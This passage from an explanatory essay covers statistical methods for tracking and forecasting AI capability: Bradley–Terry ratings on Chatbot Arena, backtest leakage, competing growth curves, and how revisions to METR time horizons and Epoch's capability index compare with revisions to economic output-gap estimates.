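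They switched to smoothing for the history of one football club, Tottenham. The smoothed curve declines towards the end of Mauricio Pochettino's time as manager, but less sharply than the filtered curve. The filtered estimate had dropped after individual defeats, and later results didn't support drops that large.

### Chatbot Arena's change of method

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one, began with Elo ratings and replaced them in December 2023. LMSYS's update *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the ratings had varied considerably with the order of the votes. A larger Elo constant let new models rise faster but made all ratings less stable. To work around the dependence on vote order, LMSYS had been shuffling the votes 1,000 times and recomputing the ratings for each order.

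The replacement was the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one fixed strength and sets the probability of winning to σ(difference in strength). The site fits all the strengths together to the complete record of votes, so the order of votes no longer matters. LMSYS said this suits AI models better than chess players because the site has every vote in one place and most models don't change. In state-space terms, each model has q = 0, so the best forecast of its rating is its current rating.

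The assumption of fixed strength fails if a company changes the model it offers under the same name, so LMSYS began to rate versions separately. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 1201 and its June version 1152, which implies that the older one would win about 57% of direct comparisons. LMSYS couldn't rule out that the site's users had changed between the two voting periods, so it brought the March version back to collect new votes, and the first 1,000 still favoured that version.

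The site, now run by a company, still uses a Bradley–Terry fit. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the current code, which can adjust for features of an answer such as its style. The code also gives extra weight to comparisons involving models with few votes, which addresses a known weakness of such fits. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry ratings were accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that Glicko was the most consistent method when the numbers differed. The researchers tested the consistency of rankings and did not test forecasts.

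Although each model's strength is fixed, the best rating on the site can rise as new models are released, so forecasting it six months ahead still requires a movement model for new releases. If all chess players improve together, their results against one another stay the same, and chess ratings can fail to show the improvement. The site's ratings have an advantage here because an old AI model with fixed weights doesn't improve, so it anchors the scale as long as people keep comparing it with new ones.

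### Backtests that use the future

The usual way to test a forecasting method is a backtest, which compares the forecast the method would have made on a past date with what followed. Leakage occurs when information from after that date gets into the forecast. A backtest that starts from smoothed estimates always leaks, because those estimates already reflect the results it is supposed to predict.

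Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 640 minutes. The real forecast, which started from the filtered estimate for GPT-5, was 329 minutes and would have been 0.96 doublings too low. The new score would have led the smoother to raise the GPT-5 estimate from 185 minutes to 210. A backtest from that smoothed estimate would forecast 374 minutes and record an error of 0.78 doublings. In a long, evenly spaced series, starting from fully smoothed estimates understates the typical error for the next reading by 17% when q/r is 0.1 and by 23% when q/r is 1.

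The settings can also leak later information into a forecast. The 180-day forecast from Claude Opus 4.5 is 843 minutes with the later drift, but it would have been 481 minutes with the 207-day doubling time available in 2025.

Leakage is harder to spot when it comes from scores that an index later re-estimates. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the ECI is fitted jointly to all results, so a model's score can shift even if its own results haven't changed. Today's score for a June 2024 model therefore depends partly on what newer models' results have shown about the benchmarks. The units also contain later information, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 150. Epoch AI has also replaced what its *Domain-specific ECI* calls a "previous, frequentist methodology" with a Bayesian one.

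Chatbot Arena's ratings have the same problem. In May 2026 the site began counting a new kind of vote, including those cast since March, and warned that scores would shift. In July, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it rescored Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July on. A backtest using today's ratings would include both changes even for dates before either had happened.

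Epoch AI compared eight growth curves using an expanding window, which kept later models out of each fit. But the scores were not the ones available at the time. For METR's time horizon, the first window ended in January 2024, while the scores came from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR published two years later. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024, before the index existed. Epoch AI took the scores from its data archive and doesn't mention re-estimating them for each window.

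This probably affects the size of the curves' errors more than their ranking, since all eight used the same scores. But the winning fit had an additional advantage because it separated reasoning models from the rest, and nobody in June 2024 could have known that this would be useful.

A stricter backtest would refit the index, the settings and the forecast at each past date, using only results published by then. If no copy of the old scores survives, the nearest substitute is to refit with the later results removed. Revisions to old scores can be large. METR's change of task suite alone raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, equivalent to almost three months of growth in the running example.

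### The choice of curve

For forecasts several years ahead, the assumed shape of growth can matter more than the estimate of today's level. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the task results behind METR's time horizons: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. On a log scale, a straight line means exponential growth, while the quadratic and the fitted power law mean that doubling times keep shrinking. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts of when the 50% time horizon would reach one month and when it would reach 125 years.

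| Curve | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |

The S-curve almost never reached a one-month or a 125-year horizon. The mean dates when the straight line and the quadratic reach them are ten months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct, so neither includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

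Choosing a different estimate of the current level has a much smaller effect. In the running example, replacing the filtered estimate of 325 minutes with the raw reading of 320 delays every crossing by three days. Starting from the most likely path in minutes delays them by three weeks. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the 12-hour reading and the filtered estimate of 8.5 hours equals only about two months of growth.

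The definition of success can affect the forecast nearly as much as the choice of curve. In the same analysis, requiring 80% success on a randomly chosen task, instead of on a task of typical difficulty for its length, lowered the horizon about tenfold. Under the straight line, this moved the date for a one-month horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. A statistician who works with METR disputed the size of the gap. He said his own model, which also averages over tasks of varying difficulty, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suggested that the analysis had not separated errors in the estimated human times from real differences in difficulty.

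A state-space model has the same problem in a different form. Its central forecast is a straight line whether the drift is constant or the slope wanders, but a wandering slope makes the range widen much faster. If the random changes in slope have variance u per unit of time, they add u × h³/3 to the variance of a forecast h units ahead. Suppose the pace, measured in doublings per year, typically changes by 0.5 over a year. These changes add only 0.01 to the variance after six months, but as much as the process noise after two years. After five years, they alone give a standard deviation of 3.2 doublings, more than a year's growth at the current pace.

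Unlike the quadratic, neither version projects that the pace will keep rising. A forecaster who considers a continued rise plausible has to include it as a separate model and decide how much weight to give it. The data help little with that decision. In the same analysis, the estimated date for a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date hardly moved from the prior. A forecaster can average the curves into one distribution, but the weights would mostly reflect their prior, so publishing each curve's date alongside the average is more informative. Short-term accuracy won't quickly show which curve is right either, because curves that match on past data tend to differ little over the next few months.

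## Judging the past when the data are revised

The smoothed estimate from the newest data is the best guide to how capable AI was at a past date. Whether a forecast or decision was reasonable at the time depends on the filtered estimate made with that date's data and settings. The two estimates can lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecast or decision.

### A decision in August 2025

Suppose that in August 2025 a company had a rule to run extra security tests once the frontier's time horizon passed 150 minutes. GPT-5 had just come out, and METR was still using its original task suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1). On TH1, the horizons were 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 94 for o3, 86 for Claude Opus 4 and 138 for GPT-5. The filter uses those readings, their published intervals and the 207-day doubling time known then. It estimates the frontier's horizon at 122 minutes, with a 17% chance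 that the true value was above 150, so the company would have skipped the tests.

By the end of January 2026, METR had switched to Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), the doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days, and Claude Opus 4.5 had provided another measurement. The smoothed estimate for the same August date was now 184 minutes, with an 86% chance that the horizon was above 150. The frontier had probably passed the threshold, but the company had good reason at the time to think it hadn't. Its decision not to run the tests was reasonable unless skipping needed tests would have been at least five times as bad as running unneeded ones, in which case even a 17% chance that the frontier had passed the threshold justified running them.

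The TH1 figures come from METR's comparison of the two suites and may differ from those it first published. For example, Kwa and colleagues gave o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, rather than the 94 in the comparison. Using 110 would raise the August estimate only from 122 minutes to 126.

### Four sources of revision

An estimate for a past date can change for four reasons:

- **Later observations:** new models add readings, and the smoother uses them to revise earlier dates.
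- **Re-estimated settings:** a longer series gives a different drift, q or r.
- **Corrected measurements:** the publisher fixes a scoring error, a human task time or a mistake in the curve fitting.
- **A changed task set or model:** the publisher adds or drops tasks, or replaces the statistical method, so the new figures measure something slightly different.

*The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) separated such causes by computing four estimates for each date, changing one thing at a time. The same steps work for the August 2025 decision, with q held at its assumed value.

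| Estimate | Readings | Doubling time | Uses later models | Horizon at GPT-5's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | TH1 | 207 days | no | 122 minutes |
| Quasi-real | TH1.1 | 207 days | no | 161 minutes |
| Quasi-final | TH1.1 | 131 days | no | 185 minutes |
| Final | TH1.1 | 131 days | yes | 184 minutes |

The new readings added 0.39 doublings, the new drift added 0.20, and the later model subtracted 0.01. Running the filter on today's data gives the quasi-final estimate of 185 minutes, which leaves out later models but uses readings and a drift that nobody had in August 2025. The company would look careless if it were judged by that estimate.

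The filter's own uncertainty doesn't predict the size of this revision either. Because the smoothed estimate already uses all the data, its remaining error is uncorrelated with the change from the filtered estimate to the smoothed one. The variance of that change is therefore the filtered variance minus the smoothed variance. For GPT-5, this gives a typical revision of 0.13 doublings, but the actual change from the real-time estimate to the final one was 0.59 doublings. The formula accounts only for the effect of later observations, and most of this revision had other causes.

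METR corrected measurements and changed tasks at the same time, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated the definitions or human times of 53 others and left 102 unchanged. Refitting the horizons on the unchanged tasks alone, then on the updated tasks, then on the full suite would isolate each effect.

The effect attributed to each change in a revision can depend on the order in which the changes are applied. METR also moved to new testing software, and it ran o3 under every combination of old and new software and tasks. If the software changes first, o3's time horizon falls from 94 minutes to 78, and the new tasks then raise it to 119. If the tasks change first, it rises from 94 minutes to 116, and the new software adds only 3 more. The estimated effect of the software is −17% in the first order and +3% in the second, partly because each set of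 runs has its own random error. A tracker should state which order it used or average the results from both.

### How METR's figures have changed

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes. TH1.1 raised this to 320 minutes in January 2026, and by late March the estimate was back down to about 294 minutes. TH1.1 also cut the upper limit of the 95% interval by over 40%, a much larger change than those in the estimate itself.

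The revisions had a larger effect on growth rates. In the 109 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 1.07 doublings on TH1 but by only 0.58 on TH1.1. Mixing GPT-5's old figure of 138 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5's new figure of 320 minutes would give 1.21 doublings, more than either suite shows.

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
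| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The near-identical figures in the first row are limited evidence that the two suites agree, because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 and the TH1.1 trend since 2019 uses their TH1 horizons. The new doubling time since 2023 falls within TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so a change this large is more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, so that TH1.1 estimates a slightly different trend.

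The March 2026 revision was strictly a correction, because the tasks and test runs stayed the same. METR fits each model's success curve by maximising a likelihood, but its code had also subtracted a penalty for steep curves. METR explains that this penalty made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and lowered 80% horizons in general. METR made the penalty negligible on 3 March. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* had reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for that model, with an interval of 6 to nearly 98 hours. The correction lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes.

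Other defensible choices would move that figure further. Leaving out the tasks whose solutions are public lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If METR retired the public tasks, the revision would be more than twice as large as the March correction.

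### How ECI scores change

METR's revisions are separate events, but the ECI can change whenever Epoch AI adds a model or a benchmark. Suppose newer models' results raise a benchmark's estimated difficulty by 0.1 without changing its slope. The estimated capability of an old model tested only on that benchmark then also rises by 0.1, or about two months of frontier progress. The change would be smaller if the old model also had results on other benchmarks.

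The published scale holds the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fixed, so new data that would revise either of them changes other models' scores instead. If new data widened the gap between these two models by 5% relative to the other gaps, all the other gaps would shrink on the published scale. Claude Fable 5 would drop from 162.5 to 161.9, even if its distance from GPT-5 in the underlying fit stayed the same.

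The four-step comparison works for the ECI only if someone has kept the old tables of benchmark results. A tracker can then apply the new method to the old results, add the new benchmarks, and finally add the new models. Without the old tables, it can't tell why a score changed.

### Revisions to the output gap

Economists have measured revisions over much longer periods. Central banks use the output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its long-run trend, to judge whether the economy is overheating. Like capability, the gap cannot be observed directly. Orphanides and van Norden used eight methods to estimate the American output gap from 1966 to 1997, using the data available in each quarter. They then compared the results with estimates from data published in early 2000.

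The typical revision was between 1.8 and 5.1 percentage points, depending on the method. For six of the eight methods, this was larger than the typical size of the output gap, measured by its standard deviation. The real-time and final estimates had opposite signs in 22% to 49% of quarters, so with the worst methods, a real-time estimate was almost useless for telling whether output was above or below trend.

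The paper separates the causes of revision for the four methods that were state-space models. The table gives the root mean square of each revision, in percentage points.

| Model | Total revision | Later observations | Re-estimated settings | Revised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 2.78 | 1.03 | 1.68 | 1.19 |
| Kuttner | 3.97 | 0.60 | 2.82 | 1.14 |
| Harvey–Clark | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
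| Gerlach–Smets | 2.17 | 1.02 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

The components don't add up to the total because they can offset or reinforce one another. The Watson and Kuttner models assume that trend growth is constant. American growth slowed over the period, so each new estimate of the constant lowered the trend and raised the past gaps. The Harvey–Clark model lets trend growth vary over time. Its parameter estimates hardly changed, and most of its revisions came from later observations. A capability tracker with a fixed drift resembles the Watson model, so if the pace of progress changed, its past estimates would be revised mainly because the drift was re-estimated. If the tracker's slope could vary, more of the revision would come from the smoother's use of later observations.

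The Kuttner and Gerlach–Smets models add inflation data to the Watson and Harvey–Clark models respectively, and both had larger total revisions than the models they extend. The inflation data contain some information, but the model has to estimate more parameters to use them. A tracker that adds a second benchmark index could have the same problem while its series is short.

The errors also persisted, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.96 between one quarter's revision and the next. At 0.9, about two thirds of an error remains a year later, so averaging neighbouring quarters removes little of it. All eight methods underestimated the gap by more than usual around business-cycle peaks, when policymakers most needed a good estimate.

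The published intervals were sometimes too narrow for errors this large. Even with uncertainty about its settings included, the Kuttner model implied a typical revision of 1.32 points, a third of the actual size. The Harvey–Clark model implied 1.75, close to the actual 1.82. For output estimates, data revisions were usually a smaller problem than the uncertain trend at the end of the series. In the August 2025 example, the new readings mattered most, perhaps because changing a suite of 170 tasks affects a measurement more than revising national accounts does.

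### When final estimates change again

The "final" estimate is only the latest one, and *The Federal Reserve's output gap* shows that the choice of final version can change how reliable past estimates appear. An earlier study had found that the Federal Reserve's real-time estimates had become much more reliable since the mid-1990s. When the final version included revisions made after the global financial crisis, the improvement was much smaller, and the revisions were still as large as the gap itself.

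Estimates of growth can change just as late. According to Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), the US Congressional Budget Office first estimated trend productivity growth for 1999 at 1.3%. After revisions published in 2021, the estimate was 2.6% to 2.7%, so even ten years would have been too short a wait to judge growth in 1999.

The August 2025 case is just as fragile, because its final estimate predates METR's March correction. If that correction lowered every reading by the full 20%, the 184-minute estimate would fall to 147 minutes, just under the company's threshold. The company would then have been right about the frontier as well as reasonable in its decision.

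However, past revisions may be larger than future ones. *Did output gap measurement improve over time* argues that better methods and new business surveys make past mistakes a poor guide to present ones. METR's larger task suite is a similar improvement, at least for models well below the limit of what it can measure.

### One-sided and two-sided estimates

The natural rate of interest is the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which output equals its potential and inflation is stable. *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (Laubach and Williams, 2003) estimated it with a Kalman filter and found the estimates very imprecise. Economists call filtered estimates of the rate "one-sided", because they use data only up to each date, and smoothed estimates "two-sided", because they also use later data.

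A central bank setting interest rates today needs the one-sided estimate, while a historian studying how the natural rate moved over forty years should use the two-sided series. The choice is harder for someone judging whether past policy was sensible. The one-sided estimate for an old date leaves out later quarters, but if the publisher has recomputed the whole series with current data and settings, that estimate is only quasi-final. It can reflect data revisions and settings that policymakers didn't have at the time.

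The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* page cites 2025 work by Cho and Williams that addresses this problem with "synthetic real-time" estimates. These apply the models to old versions of the data, so the estimate for each date uses only the data available then. They are synthetic because some are for dates before the models existed, when nobody could have made them. The page also links to notes on how the models changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, which is a source of revision separate from new data.

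Capability trackers involve the same choice. Someone who starts a tracker in 2026 can run its filter on scores from 2023 onward and reconstruct what the method would have shown, provided the old scores survive. But showing that anyone knew this in 2023 would require a figure published at the time.

### Settling forecasts on a fixed vintage

A vintage is the version of a data series as it stood on a given publication date. Forecasters should agree on the vintage before the result is known, because revisions can change who was right. Suppose two people had bet on whether METR would measure a horizon above 14 hours for any model released by the end of February 2026. According to its update log, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February and corrected the estimate on 3 March. The correction lowered the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 12, so the answer was yes on 28 February and no a week later.

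Settling a forecast on the first published figure is quick and leaves little to argue about, but it rewards forecasters whose predictions match a mistaken measurement. Waiting for corrections is more accurate but delays the result, and if the tasks change in the meantime, the new figure may not measure what people were forecasting. A reasonable compromise is to use the figure as it stands 90 days after the target date, accepting corrections made by then but ignoring changes to the task suite. The question also needs a fallback in case METR stops publishing results on the old suite or marks them as unreliable.

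A data revision can also change how surprising a result looks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours, and the forecast was above the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by year-end. With steady growth to 24 hours, the longest horizon would have been about 6.6 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. The first estimate for that model was 14.5 hours, 1.1 doublings above that path. The correction on 3 March removed about a quarter of the gap, so the forecast still looked low.

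### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is an unusually detailed scenario of future AI progress, published in April 2025. Two of its creators, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, checked its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 0.75, but they trust this figure less because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power.

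For coding ability, Lifland and Kokotajlo used METR's 80% time horizon and adjusted the calculation for TH1.1. Their grading appeared in February 2026, so it used figures from before the March correction. The forecast was made when TH1 was the only suite, and METR continued TH1 through November 2025, so they could have graded the 2025 prediction on the original series. They had a good reason to prefer the newer suite, because TH1 has very wide intervals for the strongest models. Publishing both grades would have shown whether the choice of suite affected the result.

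Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecast also came in two versions, and they report progress against both. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the right score for the public forecast, because readers saw that curve, but the 1.04 figure is more useful for judging the model's assumptions.

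Their grade for how much AI speeds up AI research mixes old and revised estimates more seriously. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. They then compared a new estimate for the end of the year with the old, higher starting point. Suppose a forecast had the speed-up rising from 1.1 to 1.3 times. If new evidence lowers the starting value to 1.0 and the latest estimate is 1.1, there has been no progress from the old start, but half the expected gain from the new one. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project agreed that the grade was arguably too harsh.

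The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the rise from 65% may be real, but the set of predictions also changed. The update dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including *AI 2027*'s prediction that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%. The best model reached only 74.5%. The update also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power and split the research speed-up into separate public and internal estimates. Grading the old set of predictions with the new data would separate actual progress from the effect of these changes.

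The difference matters because the scenario's creators also use the grade to forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the update's forecast for AI that can replace a leading company's human programmers is mid-2027. At 60%, Kokotajlo would expect it in early 2028.

### Publishing dated vintages

The best argument for leaving published figures alone is that revisions confuse readers. When TH1.1 appeared, *METR Time Horizons* treated faster estimates of progress as the most important news in the update, with horizons now growing about tenfold a year instead of doubling every seven months. Most of this apparent change came from comparing different periods. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 110 days, and the old suite already gave 109 days for models since 2024. The seven-month figure covers the whole period since 2019, and it hadn't changed.

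Showing the old and new figures for the same period would have prevented that mistake. Freezing the figures wouldn't have, and it would have left Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours after METR knew the number was wrong. METR already lets readers compare some old and new figures. Its chart offers both TH1 and TH1.1, and METR also shares its data and code and keeps a dated list of updates. But the entry for 3 March records a correction without the figures it replaced, so readers have to look elsewhere for the earlier horizon.

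A fuller record would include a dated file for every release, with the readings, their intervals, the settings and the estimates. The main chart could show the revised curve by default, with the first-published estimates as faint points, so casual readers wouldn't have to sort through a dozen versions. Each revision would be listed with its size and cause. The New York Fed's natural-rate page also lists its release dates in advance, which lets a forecaster name the vintage that will settle a question before that vintage is published.

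The archive would also help a tracker set realistic intervals. METR (2026) warns that many people overstate the precision of time horizons, and a filter's interval can contribute to this because it omits future corrections and changes of task. After a few years, the tracker could compare its first published estimates with the revised ones and widen its intervals to reflect the differences. If revisions generally improve the estimates, the typical size of a revision is a lower bound on the original error, because the revised estimates still contain errors.
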